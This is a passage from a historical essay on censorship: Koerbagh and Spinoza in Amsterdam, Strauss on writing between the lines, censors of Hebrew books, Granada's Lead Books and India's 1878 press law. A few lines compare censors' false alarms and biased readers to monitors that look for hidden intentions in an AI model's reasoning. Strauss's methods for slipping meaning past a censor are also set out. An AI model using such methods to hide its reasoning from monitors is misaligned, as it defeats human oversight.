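The sheriff demanded that Koerbagh lose his right thumb, have his tongue pierced and spend thirty years in prison. The burgomasters never seriously considered this, according to Sanders's *Een lexicograaf van de duivel*. One magistrate, Hans Bontemantel, advised only banishment, the penalty the decree of 1653 called for (de Bie, van Itterzon and Lindeboom, 1943, *Biographisch woordenboek van protestantsche godgeleerden in Nederland*). The court gave Koerbagh ten years in prison and ten years of banishment, and ordered him to pay 6,000 guilders in fines and costs. He died in October 1669, a little over a year into the sentence.

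The authorities cared who might read Koerbagh, even if they did not ask about it. In 1666 the church council had told Johannes that his worst offence was spreading his views among "ordinary and common folk", much as the Hicklin test would later depend on a book's likely readers. After the trial the burgomasters dropped a plan to burn the *Bloemhof*, because burning it would only make the public more eager to read it. For the same reason the city refused to let a local sculptor publish a rebuttal of the book. The magistrates also pronounced the sentence behind closed doors, because they wanted as few people as possible to hear of Koerbagh's ideas.

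The court had a volume made for each of its members, containing the printed sheets of *A Light* and a handwritten copy of the rest. Two of these volumes survive, and without them the book would probably be lost.

### The Treatise in Latin

Spinoza and his publisher took more care. Spinoza Web, an online catalogue of his works, dates the first edition of the *Treatise* to late 1669 or the first months of 1670. The title page named no author and gave the place as Hamburg and the publisher as Henricus Künraht. The real publisher was Jan Rieuwertsz of Amsterdam.

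None of this hid the book from the people best able to read Latin philosophy, who included many of those most anxious to suppress it. By May 1670 the German theologian Jacob Thomasius was calling the book "a godless document" that every country should ban at once. Political Theology's *A Book Forged in Hell*, a preview of Steven Nadler's study of the *Treatise*, also quotes a professor at Utrecht who wanted it buried "in an eternal oblivion". The Amsterdam church council complained in June.

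In February 1671 Spinoza wrote to Jarig Jelles, an Amsterdam friend (Letter 44). A professor had told him that somebody had translated the *Treatise* into Dutch and somebody else was about to print it. Spinoza begged Jelles to find out more and, if possible, to stop the printing. He wrote that the authorities "undoubtedly would" prohibit the book if it came out in Dutch, and that many of his friends would be sorry to see this happen.

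This is the best direct evidence that language mattered, because Spinoza had every reason to judge the danger correctly and had seen what happened to Koerbagh. But he was predicting what officials would do, and he was only partly right about the Latin. Although no Dutch edition appeared, the Court of Holland banned the *Treatise* on 19 July 1674. The same order covered Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan*, a collection of anti-Trinitarian writings, and *Philosophy the Interpreter of Holy Scripture*, a Latin work by Spinoza's friend Lodewijk Meyer. That September, a church synod thanked Holland's leading official, Gaspar Fagel, for his help, according to Spinoza Web.

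Spinoza's book had therefore been on sale for more than four years before the province banned it, whereas the sheriff began seizing Koerbagh's within about two weeks. Before the ban, Rieuwertsz issued a second Latin printing, in 1672, with the same false imprint, according to Spinoza Web. Another edition followed under invented titles, and some copies came bound with Meyer's book, according to Spinoza Web's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus (T.3e variant of TTP), 8vo*.

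The trade continued after the ban. Spinoza Web's *Tractatus Theologico-Politicus (T.4 variant), 4to* records another Latin printing after 1676, again from "Künraht" of "Hamburg". In 1678 Rieuwertsz published a French translation while posing as a publisher in Leiden.

Dutch readers waited much longer. The contents list of *Printing Spinoza*, a bibliography of the seventeenth-century editions, includes a cancelled Dutch translation of 1687. In *Translating the New Philosophy in the Dutch Early Enlightenment (1640–1720)*, van der Deijl (2025) describes two others, which appeared under false publishers' names in 1693, sixteen years after Spinoza's death, and in 1694. The first had Latin terms printed in its margins. The rival publisher complained in his preface that these were useless, since anyone who knew Latin would not be reading a translation.

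### How much of the difference was due to language

Hamans argues that Koerbagh was convicted less for his ideas than for publishing them in Dutch, which every literate inhabitant of Amsterdam could read. Israel gives more weight to the books' content and tone. He quotes another scholar's judgement that they were "far more outspokenly anti-Christian" than anything Spinoza dared to write, and thinks this explains the severity of the punishment. Leeuwenburgh thinks Spinoza stayed safe because he wrote in Latin, put his name on only one book, and kept the *Ethics*, his main work, in a drawer until he died.

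Hamans mentions Meyer's book, but it fits the paper's argument poorly. The book appeared anonymously in Latin in 1666 and caused a commotion. A Dutch translation came out the next year, and nobody was prosecuted for either edition.

| Book | Language | Author's name | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meyer, 1666 | Latin | Absent | No prosecution; provincial ban in 1674 |
| Meyer, 1667 | Dutch | Absent | No prosecution |
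| Koerbagh, *Bloemhof*, 1668 | Dutch | On most copies | Seizure within about two weeks; author imprisoned |
| Spinoza, *Treatise*, 1670 | Latin | Absent | Provincial ban in 1674; author never tried |

The *Bloemhof* was the only one of these four books to give its author's name, and the only one that led to its author's imprisonment. Some copies carry only a pseudonym and a false Leiden imprint, while others give Koerbagh's real name and professions. Sanders reports one theory, that the pseudonymous copies were for the shops and the signed ones for friends, but some copies contain both title pages. The magistrates easily found out whom to summon.

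Spinoza's authorship was less well hidden than Meyer's. According to the University of Cambridge's *Another Letter to V.C*, the English philosopher Henry More was already discussing Spinoza in connection with the *Treatise* in a letter that may date from December 1671. But gossip is much weaker evidence of authorship than a signed title page. The false imprint also helped protect Spinoza, because it gave the authorities no printer to question. Koerbagh's second book, by contrast, failed when his printer took fright.

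The books also differ in tone. Meyer argued that philosophy should decide what Scripture means, which was provocative but abstract. Koerbagh wrote that Catholic priests could make a man out of a little piece of baked flour, which even God could not do. An official might have ignored an anonymous Dutch treatise on interpretation but still acted against mockery like Koerbagh's.

Protectors explain less of the difference between the two men. Koerbagh seemed well protected, since his former guardian, Lambert Reijnst, was one of the burgomasters in 1668, but Reijnst's colleagues carefully kept him out of the case. A change of government does not explain the difference either, because the same regime was in power when Koerbagh went to prison and when Spinoza's *Treatise* appeared. The French invasion of 1672 brought that regime down, which may help explain why the *Treatise* was not banned until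 1674.

The comparison lacks a signed Latin book as rude as the *Bloemhof*. Spinoza's one signed book, an account of Descartes's philosophy, was too tame to serve. Without such a case, nobody can say what Latin alone would have done for Koerbagh. It probably would have slowed the church council down and kept the book away from the "common folk", the readers who worried the council most. But denying the Trinity would still have been illegal, and his name on the book would still have identified him as its author. Koerbagh's use of his name therefore seems to explain best why he went to prison, while the choice of language helps explain how fast the response came and why Spinoza's anonymous book could circulate for four years.

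Spinoza and Koerbagh's friendship left few traces. Someone appears to have carefully removed Koerbagh's name from Spinoza's published letters, according to *Koerbagh, Adriaan (1632-1669)* (2025), an entry in *The Cambridge Spinoza Lexicon*.

### Strauss on writing past a censor

Spinoza's precautions concealed his identity and limited his audience, but Thomasius and others easily found things to condemn. Strauss was interested in writers who went further and hid their arguments even from readers fluent in the language.

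He gave an imaginary example in which a respected historian in a totalitarian country comes to doubt the official account of religion. The historian publishes a long attack on the liberal view, full of quotations and petty detail, and so dull that nobody would suspect it. He has to state the liberal view in order to attack it, and for three or four sentences in the middle his writing becomes lively and makes the case better than the liberals ever did. The censor takes the book to be loyal, but a clever young reader notices the change in style and goes back to the beginning.

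Strauss wrote that the method depends on the fact that "thoughtless men are careless readers". He recognized that a careful reader might work out the message and report the author, but he answered that this kind of writing could not exist unless thoughtful people were, on the whole, trustworthy. The early history of the *Treatise* casts some doubt on this answer, since professors of theology are careful readers too.

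His argument that a careful writer of ordinary intelligence has an advantage over the cleverest censor is stronger. If a prosecutor finds a sentence that undermines the official doctrine, the author can call it a slip. The prosecutor must then show that the author is too good a writer to make such a mistake and was writing at his usual level on that page. This is very hard to prove, because even the best writers make mistakes.

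Strauss limited this claim to persecution that keeps "within the bounds of legal procedure". The limit matters because the burden of proof falls on the censor only where a book may circulate until someone proves a case against it. If every book needs a licence first, the default is refusal, and a censor can reject a manuscript because one sentence makes him uneasy.

### When reading between the lines is justified

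The main objection to Strauss is that a reader who expects a hidden meaning can find one anywhere. If an orthodox statement may be a cover and a contradiction may be a signal, almost any long book will contain evidence of a hidden meaning. *The Persecution of Writing*, an article on Strauss and censorship, observes that he allowed that every text might have a hidden core. In 1969 the historian Quentin Skinner argued that Strauss's view of readers protects such findings from criticism, because a believer can call anyone who misses the message a careless reader.

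Strauss knew that reading between the lines needed rules, and he set out several. Interpreters should do it only where it is at least as exact as reading normally. They must begin with what the author explicitly says, and understand the context and plan of the whole work. Before deleting or correcting an awkward passage, they must consider every reasonable way of reading it, including as irony. They must not assume that a character in a dialogue speaks for the author. Strauss also held that if a master of writing makes blunders that would shame "an intelligent high school boy", they are probably deliberate, especially if he discusses deliberate blunders somewhere.

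He added two tests. First, the author must have written at a time when law or custom enforced some orthodoxy. Second, suspicion is reasonable when an able writer, who knows the orthodox view thoroughly and upholds it everywhere else, quietly contradicts one of its essential points in passing.

The first test excludes very little, because Strauss's list of philosophers who witnessed or suffered persecution runs from Anaxagoras to Kant. The second is more useful, but it relies on a judgement that the author was too able to have made a mistake, which Strauss thought a prosecutor could hardly prove. He replied that historians are not in court, and that winning an argument is different from understanding a great writer.

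Historians have reached opposite conclusions from the same books. Until the nineteenth century, scholars took the medieval Muslim philosopher Averroes for an enemy of all religion. After the French historian Ernest Renan attacked this as a legend, they came to regard him as a loyal believer. Scholars likewise once considered Hobbes an atheist and later took a milder view of him. Strauss thought the intellectual climate had changed more than the evidence, and he pointed out that ordinary methods had not produced agreement either. His point is fair, but it does not show that his own method would do better.

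Montesquieu is a better case for Strauss, because there is evidence from outside the text. George Sabine, a leading historian of political thought, could find no arrangement in *The Spirit of the Laws* and thought an extraordinary amount of it was irrelevant. But the mathematician d'Alembert, a contemporary of Montesquieu, had written that the obscurity was intentional. He said Montesquieu had veiled certain important truths so that they would not harm some readers but would still reach the wise. A statement like this gives readers a reason to look for hidden meaning that does not come from their own ingenuity, though it does not show what any particular chapter secretly means.

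Ad Fontes' *Strauss vs Lewis* argues that Strauss's case is not "completely ridiculous" but is perhaps unfair to historians. This middle position seems about right.

### Missed messages and false accusations

An overseer looking for hidden messages can miss real ones or see them in innocent texts, and guarding against one mistake makes the other more likely. Suppose ten books in a thousand contain a hidden message. A suspicious censor catches nine of them but also misreads 5 percent of the innocent books, or about fifty, so roughly five accusations in six are false. A censor who demands more evidence wrongly accuses only five authors but catches only four of the ten books. The same arithmetic applies to a program that looks for hidden intentions in an AI model's reasoning, if most of what it reads is innocent.

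These figures are invented, and a real censor could not calculate them. To know how often he was wrong, he would need some books whose hidden messages he had learned about in another way. A laboratory can test a letter for invisible ink by developing it, but an ambiguous sentence can usually be checked only against another reader's opinion. Better readers can reduce both kinds of error, but a censor who only becomes more suspicious will find more hidden messages even if the books do not contain more.

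How much evidence to demand depends on how much harm a mistake would do. A historian who wrongly decides that Hobbes was an atheist will face some hostile reviews. A magistrate who makes the same mistake about a living author may send an innocent person to prison. So the historian can reasonably follow up a suspicion that the magistrate ought to ignore, and a censor can reasonably reread a book on evidence that would not justify banning it.

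The Amsterdam magistrates had to make this choice about Johannes Koerbagh. They had found that he held suspicious opinions and knew Hebrew, and that his brother Adriaan could not have managed the Hebrew alone. The sheriff wanted Johannes flogged and imprisoned for twelve years. Johannes admitted only to correcting some inoffensive passages, and Adriaan supported him. Bontemantel argued that Johannes had at most said the wrong things in conversation and had already spent ten weeks in custody, so he should pay the costs and go home, and the other magistrates agreed.

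The man they released was probably guilty under the law of the time. Leeuwenburgh thinks it very likely that Johannes helped with the books. In January 1671 he spoke at a meeting of 400 people in Amsterdam where, the church council noted, he again denied the divinity of Christ, which he took care never to do in writing.

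## Hebrew and Arabic texts whose censors depended on borrowed readers

The magistrates who tried Koerbagh could read his books themselves. Most church officials in Italy could not read Hebrew, and the archbishop of Granada knew little Arabic when Arabic books began to turn up on a hill outside his city. They had to rely on readers who usually had their own interest in the outcome, and they could not easily tell when that interest had affected the reading.

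### The revisers of Hebrew books in Italy

In September 1553 the Roman Inquisition burned the Talmud, the collection of rabbinic law and debate, in the Campo de' Fiori, and other Italian cities followed. These burnings didn't require anyone to read the books. According to Raz-Krakotzkin's *The Censor, the Editor, and the Text* (2007), the Church gradually moved from burning to a more elaborate system that covered all Hebrew literature, banning some books and removing passages from others. Jewish leaders had lobbied for the change because they would otherwise have lost almost every book they owned. The Church provided the censors, and the Jewish communities agreed to pay them.

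Most of the censors were converts from Judaism, since few other people in Italy both knew Hebrew well and had the Church's trust. A censor went through each copy, inked over words or whole passages, sometimes wrote in a replacement, and signed the book at the end. A few men did most of this work. Notes in about 500 manuscripts from the period in the Günzburg family's collection, now in Moscow, name 27 censors, but five men wrote the great majority of the notes.

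A signature gave a book's owner only limited protection. The Jewish Encyclopedia's *Censorship of Hebrew Books* explains that the Church authorised no full censors of Hebrew books, because it did not want to give a Jewish book, even after careful cuts, the approval it gave to other works. The three converts whom the bishop of Mantua appointed in 1595 were strictly "revisers". Their signatures did not certify that a book was acceptable, so a later reviser could go through it again, and many surviving copies have several signatures.

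### Domenico's twenty rules

The revisers' main manual was *Sefer ha-zikuk (The Book of Expurgation)* by Domenico Gerosolimitano, or Dominic of Jerusalem, a former rabbi. According to the Posen Library's *Domenico Gerosolomitano*, he came to Italy at the beginning of the 1590s, converted in 1593, and worked as a censor in Mantua, Milan and Rome. He finished the manual in Mantua on 1 August 1596. Rabello's *Domenico Gerosolimitano* describes it as a list of all the passages in Hebrew literature that the Inquisition objected to. It circulated in manuscript, since nobody printed an index for censors of Hebrew books in the sixteenth century, and four copies survive. Censors used it to remove thousands of passages, according to the Bridwell Library's *Hebrew expurgations*.

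Domenico also set out twenty general rules. A clerk who knew only the Hebrew alphabet could have followed a few of them, such as the order to erase "heretic" wherever it appeared, but most required someone who understood the passage. If a text said something shameful about a "gentile", the reviser had to change the word to *akum*, an abbreviation of the Hebrew for "worshippers of stars and constellations", so that the insult fell on pagans. The original word could stay in discussions of Jewish law on matters such as the Sabbath or forbidden food, unless they mentioned idolatry. If a passage about the "nations" clearly meant the Christians of the day, the reviser had to delete all of it, because "it is worse to edit it to akum", which would have added another insult by calling living Christians star-worshippers.

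Some corrections were as small as changing "is" to "was" where an author had written that the uncircumcised state "is repulsive". A commentary could explain a disputed Bible verse in the Jewish way, as long as it did not attack the Christian reading or offer proof of its own. A book could mention Jews who had died for their faith in Spain and Portugal, but not describe them as saints. The reviser replaced the word "apostate", which applied to men like Domenico, with *akum* in neutral passages and erased it in hostile ones.

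According to the Penn Libraries, church censors were instructed to erase passages that gave Jews hope of redemption and a Messiah, in order to hasten their conversion. None of Domenico's twenty rules forbids that hope in itself, although one requires removing praise of Israel that implicitly discredits Christians. Perhaps other instructions covered it, or perhaps the revisers in practice cared more about insults to Christianity than about Jewish hopes for redemption.

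### Missed passages and faded ink

Domenico warned that the work required much study, and the books he signed show that he did not follow his own rules closely. Revisers had to remember so many exceptions that one could easily pass a sentence that another deleted from a different copy. Some deletions protected nobody, because the rules ordered revisers to erase the names of festivals such as Saturnalia, which no Christian had celebrated for centuries.

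The deletions did not always last, either. The revisers' pen ink often faded to a pale brown, while the printers' ink, made of soot and oil, stayed black, so the print underneath became legible again. In other cases the loss may be permanent. Censors worked on three manuscripts of Abraham ibn Ezra's second commentary on Genesis, parts of which are now missing.

Popper's *The Censorship of Hebrew Books* (1899) describes the censorship mainly as suppression by revisers who worked carelessly and unevenly. Raz-Krakotzkin argues that the regulation of Hebrew printing also made it possible for Hebrew literature to enter Christian culture. In Raz-Krakotzkin's account, Christian scholars, rabbis and converts worked together in the print shops as editors and censors, so censorship was part of preparing a book for print. Rabbis and lay leaders also censored Hebrew books on their own, but *Sixteenth-century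 jewish internal censorship of hebrew books* notes that they left few records of it.

Domenico's rules give some support to both accounts. Changing "is" to "was" is an editor's correction, and the rule on disputed verses still allowed writers to explain Judaism without polemic. But a rabbi who softened a sentence because an inquisitor might otherwise seize the book had little choice, so he and the censor were hardly equal partners.

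When a text was censored after printing, a line of ink showed later readers that something was missing, much as a page of Italian did in Bohn's Martial. Changes made before printing left no visible sign. *Akum* stayed in ordinary editions for centuries, and many readers must have taken it for the author's own word.

### Two presses for the Russian Empire

Russia had the same shortage of readers two centuries later. When Emperor Paul I reorganised censorship in 1796 and 1797, none of the officials chosen for the committees could read Hebrew, according to *Official censorship of Jewish publications in Vilnius*. The government therefore employed Jews, and it continued to use Jews or converts. The Jewish Press dates the first appointments to Riga in 1797 and describes the early censorship as haphazard. In 1827 Wolf Tugendhold became the censor in Vilna, while his brother Jakub did the same work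 in Warsaw.

Wolf Tugendhold was a maskil, a supporter of the Jewish Enlightenment. The maskilim wanted to reduce the influence of the Hasidim, a movement of popular piety that published much devotional literature. Some maskilim reported Hasidic libraries that contained uncensored books. The interior minister, Count Bludov, responded in October 1836 with a stricter law (Bodleian Libraries, 2014). It closed every Hebrew press in the empire except one in Vilna and one in Kiev, each of which would have its own censors.

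On this account, the law was a response to uncensored Hasidic books, not an attempt by Bludov to match the number of new books to the number of people who could read them. It still had something of that effect, because printers could no longer legally issue a Hebrew book without a censor on hand. The Kiev press never opened, and Vilna had the only one until 1847, when a second opened in Zhitomir instead. The State Council worked on new rules in 1845, and its file, the Department of Laws' *On the approval of the provision on Jewish printing houses*, includes a note by the education minister, S. Uvarov.

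The same law created a great deal of extra reading. Owners had a year to take every uncensored book to the local police, and a special commission of rabbis had to examine them all and report the suspicious ones to the ministry. The law did not distinguish between books by the Hasidim and books against them, so it covered the works of the maskilim too.

### The Lead Books of Granada

The authorities in Italy and Russia knew roughly what a Hebrew book was and who had written it, but those in Granada did not know this about the texts found there. In 1588 workmen demolishing the minaret of the city's former Great Mosque found a lead box containing a bone, a piece of cloth and a parchment in Arabic, Spanish and Latin. In February 1595 a treasure hunter found an inscribed lead plate in a cave on Valparaíso, a hill outside the city, and two months later the first of the Lead Books appeared there.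 Each book consisted of small round lead leaves, five to eight centimetres across, engraved in an archaic-looking Arabic script and strung together on a lead cord. By 1606 there were twenty-two books.

The lead books were supposedly written by two Arab brothers, disciples of St James in the first century. One was Cecilio, whom Granada honoured as its first bishop. Searchers on the hill also found ashes and bones that they took to be his. *The Lead Books of the Sacromonte* (van Koningsveld and Wiegers, 2024) explains that this authorship would have given Arabs and their language a place in the earliest Christian history of Spain. That mattered to the Moriscos, the converted Muslims and their descendants, who had rebelled in 1568 and whom the king began expelling in 1609.

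The archbishop, Pedro de Castro, wanted the relics to be genuine, and he needed someone to read the books.

### The archbishop's translators

Two Morisco physicians, Miguel de Luna and Alonso del Castillo, had already translated the parchment for Castro's predecessor. In 1595 and 1596 they translated the first Lead Books. Both declared them under oath to be authentic early Christian documents. Castillo said that no "Moor" in Granada could have written such texts, and estimated their age at 1,000 to 2,000 years.

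Translators had a good deal of freedom in interpreting the Arabic. Two of the early books end with the creed "M R Allah", which gives only the first letters of two words. A Muslim could complete it as *Muhammad rasul Allah*, "Muhammad is the messenger of God". But the letters fit *al-Masih ruh Allah*, "the Messiah is the spirit of God", equally well, and other Lead Books do call Jesus the spirit of God. The parchment was even more ambiguous, because its writer had usually omitted the dots that distinguish Arabic letters of the same shape. Castillo read one word as "threefold", a reference to the Trinity, while Ahmad al-Hajari, a Morisco who was secretly a Muslim, read it as a word for something pure and unmixed.

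Castro did try to get independent readings. In the summer of 1596 he appointed a committee that included Luna and Diego de Urrea, who held the chair of Arabic at Alcalá. Each member transcribed and translated the parchment on his own. Luna and Urrea then compared the results and combined them into a single version, which everyone reportedly accepted. Luna, who had already declared the parchment ancient, therefore helped settle the differences between his own reading and the others.

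Urrea may not have said what he thought. In a letter of 1633, the historian Luis Tribaldos claimed that Urrea had seen many signs of Muslim doctrine in the books but hid this while translating in front of the archbishop. The Marquis of Estepa, who defended the books, did not believe the claim, but several people who worked on the texts had reason to know what happened to critics.

| Reader | Conclusion | What followed |
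|---|---|---|
| Luna, from 1588 | Ancient and Christian | Became the king's Arabic interpreter by July 1596 |
| Ignacio de las Casas, 1597–98 | Supported the books, then turned against them | Castro told him to leave at once, without his transcriptions |
| Gonçalo de Ayala, about 1608 | Found two hills in Mecca named in the last book | Castro wrote "nonsensical notes" on his drafts |
| Marcos Dobelio, about 1611 | Forgeries by Moriscos | Castro paid him 100 escudos and dismissed him |

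Castro searched widely for people who knew Arabic, and he seems to have sincerely believed in the books. But he judged readers' competence by their conclusions. As the search went on, the surviving translations increasingly agreed with him, and this agreement was very weak evidence.

Las Casas, a Morisco Jesuit, thought some of the translators were also easy to pressure. He wrote that one of them could be made to say and unsay whatever people wanted, and that the others in the room got orthodox sentences out of him by questioning him phrase by phrase. According to one account, both sides paid the Maronite scholar Juan Bautista Hesronita, who took money from the archbishop's agent before writing in favour of the books and later from their enemies. Estepa denied that Castro had bribed him.

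Some of the best objections required no Arabic. The biblical scholar Benito Arias Montano examined the parchment and noted that its Latin letters were modern, the ink was poor and made to look old, and the scribe had used a quill where he would have expected a reed. Others pointed out that a text supposedly from Nero's time contained Castilian Spanish. Gregorio López Madera answered that Castilian was the original language of Spain and did not come from Latin. *Bernardo de Aldrete, Humanist and Laminario* (2003) describes Aldrete's detailed argument that Castilian did come from Latin.

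None of this settled the matter, partly because the Spanish bishops could judge relics but only Rome could judge the texts, as Pope Clement VIII had reminded them in January 1596. In April 1600 a council in Granada accordingly approved the veneration of the relics, although the case for them depended heavily on what the texts said.

### Six translations in Rome

The Lead Books went to Madrid in 1632 and reached the Vatican in 1643. Two years later six scholars began to work on them, including Athanasius Kircher, a Jesuit polymath, and Ludovico Marracci, who later translated the Quran into Latin. They met three times a week. As in Granada, each had to make his own transcription and translation, but this time a notary copied all six translations into parallel columns, where anyone could see the differences, and cardinals supervised the comparison.

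The transcriptions alone took until October 1646. Comparing the translations took until 1652, and corrections continued until 1655.

Bartolomeo de Pettorano, one of the six, believed the books were ancient and Christian, and defended them until he died in 1688. Marracci, a lifelong polemicist against Islam, thought they were full of Muslim doctrine. These two men corrected the Latin text, and the other translators accepted their corrections. Their agreement on what the words meant is much better evidence than the agreement in Granada, because each had a reason to object to any translation that favored the other's view.

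It did not make them agree about what the Lead Books were. In 1666 nine assessors gave written opinions, and Marracci's, by far the most thorough, filled 128 leaves. He showed how often the books echoed the Quran and Islamic tradition, and how often they departed from the Bible in ways that matched those sources. This part of his work was less independent of the Spanish quarrel, because he clearly used Dobelio's research, although he did not name him. Dobelio had compared one of the Lead Books with Arabic manuscripts that Moriscos had hidden in a cave near Pastrana. On 6 March 1682 Pope Innocent XI condemned the books for their Muslim heresies.

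### Did the translators write the books?

Almost no modern scholar accepts the Lead Books as early Christian documents. The texts draw on Islamic traditions and on prophecies that circulated among Moriscos at the time, which is strong evidence that Moriscos wrote them, though it is harder to say which ones.

Van Koningsveld and Wiegers name Luna as the main author, and the circumstances look incriminating. He had owned a garden at the foot of Valparaíso since about 1570. In 1589 he finished an invented history of the Arab conquest of Spain, which he presented as a translation from Arabic, and in 1595 he cited it as evidence that the parchment was authentic. He also asked the king for a salary and a post on the basis of his translations.

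Their more technical argument concerns a coded commentary on the parchment, which the writer had set out as a square of letters. Castillo tried and failed to read it. Only Luna produced a coherent interpretation, and van Koningsveld and Wiegers suspect that he had a legible copy. They add that a poem in one of the Lead Books, again in Luna's reading, has exactly the same structure, which suggests that the same person wrote both. This is suggestive but partly circular, because the two texts would also have the same structure if Luna had made up a meaning for both. Arias Montano had already remarked that whoever had got clear words out of the parchment must have been a good diviner.

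In Inquisition testimony between 1600 and 1603, witnesses reported that Luna had told a Morisco friend that the lead leaves contained Jesus's own denial that he was God. If this is true, Luna was deceiving Castro about what the books said, but he could have known their contents from translating them, without having written them. In 1618 a physician named Alonso, very probably Luna's son, told inquisitors that the Lead Books contained the complete Catholic truth and that the Quran was also divine revelation. Alonso knew the books well, but Luna had sent transcriptions to his son in Rome, so Alonso could have learned about them by reading.

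The evidence against Castillo is weaker. Dobelio accused both men repeatedly but never offered proof. Castillo could not decode the parchment, and he had once advised the king not to trust Luna, so they would have made unlikely partners. However, the chronicler Luis del Mármol wrote that Castillo liked to tell people about an old Morisco called el-Meriní, who had predicted before the rebellion that a great prophecy would come to light when a tower was pulled down. El-Meriní died in 1568, and his papers had reportedly passed to Luna. The parchment may therefore have been planned, or even begun, twenty years before anyone found it.

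Historians still disagree about who was behind the forgery. Drayson's *The Lead Books of Granada* titles its chapter on Castillo "Prime Suspect", while García-Arenal and Rodríguez Mediano's *The Orient in Spain* titles its own "Translator, Author?" Others suspect Francisco López Tamarid, a priest who interpreted for the Inquisition. Luna probably had a hand in the forgery, though this evidence does not prove it, and Castillo should be cleared.

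### What each remedy cost

Castro had this difficulty whether or not Luna had forged the books, because Luna owed his advancement to them and would have lost it if he had told the archbishop they were fakes. Asking a reader to take more care reduces ordinary mistakes, which make him sometimes too strict and sometimes too lenient. It does not help when the reader has a stake in the text, because his mistakes then all tend the same way.

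Hired readers were fairly cheap and worked quickly. Luna translated the parchment in five days. The Italian revisers had interests of their own. A recent convert might cut more to prove his loyalty, while a man who lived on fees from Jewish communities had a reason to sign quickly. But the revisers' work was easier to check than Luna's, because their deletions were visible on the page and the books' owners, who knew Hebrew, could see what had been removed. Castro had only the translation, and he sent away the people best able to correct it.

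Independent translations dealt with this problem only when someone protected their independence. Granada had five translators but let two of them merge the results. Rome kept six translations side by side and took ten years to produce an agreed text of twenty-two small books. Meanwhile, pilgrims were visiting the relics, which Granada's cathedral still has. Adding readers also achieves little if they all start from the same mistakes. Estepa's team finished a complete translation in about six months around 1630, but relied partly on Luna's transcriptions. The same caution applies to AI systems that read the output of other AI systems.

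Limiting the volume of text, as Russia did in 1836, lets a few readers see everything new. Russia's limit mostly hurt people who had done nothing wrong, because printers lost their businesses and readers lost harmless books along with the suspect ones. It also did nothing to improve the censors' reading. Russia still depended on readers whom its officials could not check, and because only one press operated for the next eleven years, a censor's mistake or grudge could keep a book out of print throughout the empire.

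## The Indian press law of 1878 and a newspaper that changed language

Under a press law the British passed in India in 1878, a newspaper in an Indian language could lose its press for an article that an English-language paper could print freely. Within a week of the law's passage, the Calcutta weekly *Amrita Bazar Patrika* dropped its Bengali columns and published only in English.

The viceroy, Lord Lytton, and his Council introduced and passed the law in a single sitting on 14 March 1878. Its formal purpose was "the better control of publications in Oriental languages", and people soon called it the Vernacular Press Act. Sir Alexander Arbuthnot, who moved the bill, explained that giving the usual public notice might have caused agitation, according to that day's *Abstract of the Proceedings* of the Council of the Governor General of India.

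### Bonds, warnings and seizures

The Act let a magistrate, with the provincial government's approval, make a newspaper's printer or publisher sign a bond promising not to print anything likely to cause disaffection towards the government or hatred between races, castes or religions, and not to use the paper for extortion. The magistrate could demand the bond money as a deposit. If the paper broke these rules, whether or not anyone had signed a bond, the provincial government could publish a warning. After a second offence, the government could seize the press and keep the deposit. A publisher could avoid all this by agreeing to show proofs to an official and leave out whatever the official objected to.

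The publisher could not go to court and could appeal only to the Governor General in Council, meaning Lytton and his colleagues. The Penal Code already punished sedition, but Arbuthnot argued that trials caused excitement and made the accused look important. Lytton had recently refused to let two provincial governments prosecute newspapers, partly because the law made a conviction doubtful and partly because even a conviction would advertise the articles. Amsterdam's burgomasters had decided against burning Koerbagh's dictionary for much the same reason.

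The law's main powers applied only where the Governor General extended them. Arbuthnot did not expect to need them in Madras, where he considered the Indian-language papers harmless.

### Why papers in English were exempt

The exemption depended on a paper's language, not on who owned it. The Spectator reported that week that the law did not affect papers in English, "whether by Europeans or Natives".

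Earlier press laws in India had made no such distinction. During the rebellion of 1857, Lord Canning's government restricted newspapers in every language and first used its powers against an English one, the *Friend of India*. It had considered treating the two groups differently but could not see how to do so, because Indians already owned papers in English and wrote them almost entirely for Indian readers. Arbuthnot read this explanation to the Council, admitted that critics might call the new bill class legislation, and went ahead with it.

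He and his colleagues defended the exemption by describing the readers. G. H. P. Evans, another member, called English in India "to some extent a learned language" and compared it with Latin. Scholars in Europe, he said, could print classical works in praise of republics without anyone seeing harm in it, but a writer who told the masses the same thing in their own language would soon have been in prison. (The ban on Spinoza's *Treatise* suggests that Latin was less safe than Evans thought.)

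Other speakers compared the bill with laws on indecency. Sir John Strachey mentioned the laws against obscene books and plays, and Banglapedia's *Vernacular Press Act, 1878* notes that an act of 1876 had already dealt with allegedly seditious drama. Lytton cited the Obscene Publications Act of 1857 and said that nobody would give schoolboys certain works of physiology that were suitable for medical students. This is the reasoning of the Hicklin case applied to politics. Lytton accepted its consequence, telling the Council that an Indian editor might be ruined for repeating what an English editor had published without punishment.

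### What the translators left out

Few of the officials who made this law could have read the newspapers it covered. In October 1878 Arbuthnot told the Council of the Governor General of India that the only Europeans who saw them were a limited number of officials, who studied them as part of their duties. Everyone else relied on translators, who produced regular reports and extracts in English.

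*The Indian Press 1870–1880* counts 159 extracts that the government put before the Council as evidence. Two hundred weekly papers would print more than ten thousand issues a year, so the extracts could all have come from less than 2 percent of one year's issues. The extracts showed that some papers had printed fierce attacks on British rule, but not how common such attacks were. E. C. Morgan, a member who voted for the bill, acknowledged that he was judging the papers only by the extracts he had seen.

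The translators' reports also missed things that officials wanted to know. One of the Act's two purposes was to stop editors from blackmailing Indian princes and officials, but Lytton conceded that the reports probably seldom recorded such cases. He had looked in them for an article then at issue in a libel case in a Madras court, and could not find it. For evidence of blackmail he relied on letters and on the reports of local officials.

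Jokes were another difficulty. T. H. Thornton, who had spent almost twenty years in the Punjab, summarized for the Council a recent article from a Delhi paper which argued that Hindus and the English were one race. Its proofs included that both ate pork, and that some Hindus wore a sacred thread while Englishmen wore braces. Thornton took this as a serious argument and as evidence of how simple the paper's readers were. The article may well have been a parody, but it is hard to tell from a summary in English.

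In Thornton's other main example, a joke was lost in the opposite direction, from English into Indian languages. Two or three years earlier, the general at Lahore had arranged to send some artillery to Amritsar by train, as a test. An English newspaper in Lahore joked that he would take the city by storm. Indian-language papers translated this literally, and the people of Amritsar shut their shops until officials reassured them. Thornton blamed the readers' credulity, but the alarm had begun with an English paper, which the Act did not cover.

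### The *Patrika* changes language

Sisir Kumar Ghosh founded the *Amrita Bazar Patrika* in 1868 in the Bengal village it was named after. In the popular story, he defeated the Act by turning a Bengali newspaper into an English one overnight. In The Better India's version, the paper had been reporting in Bengali "all this time" and became bilingual with its next issue.

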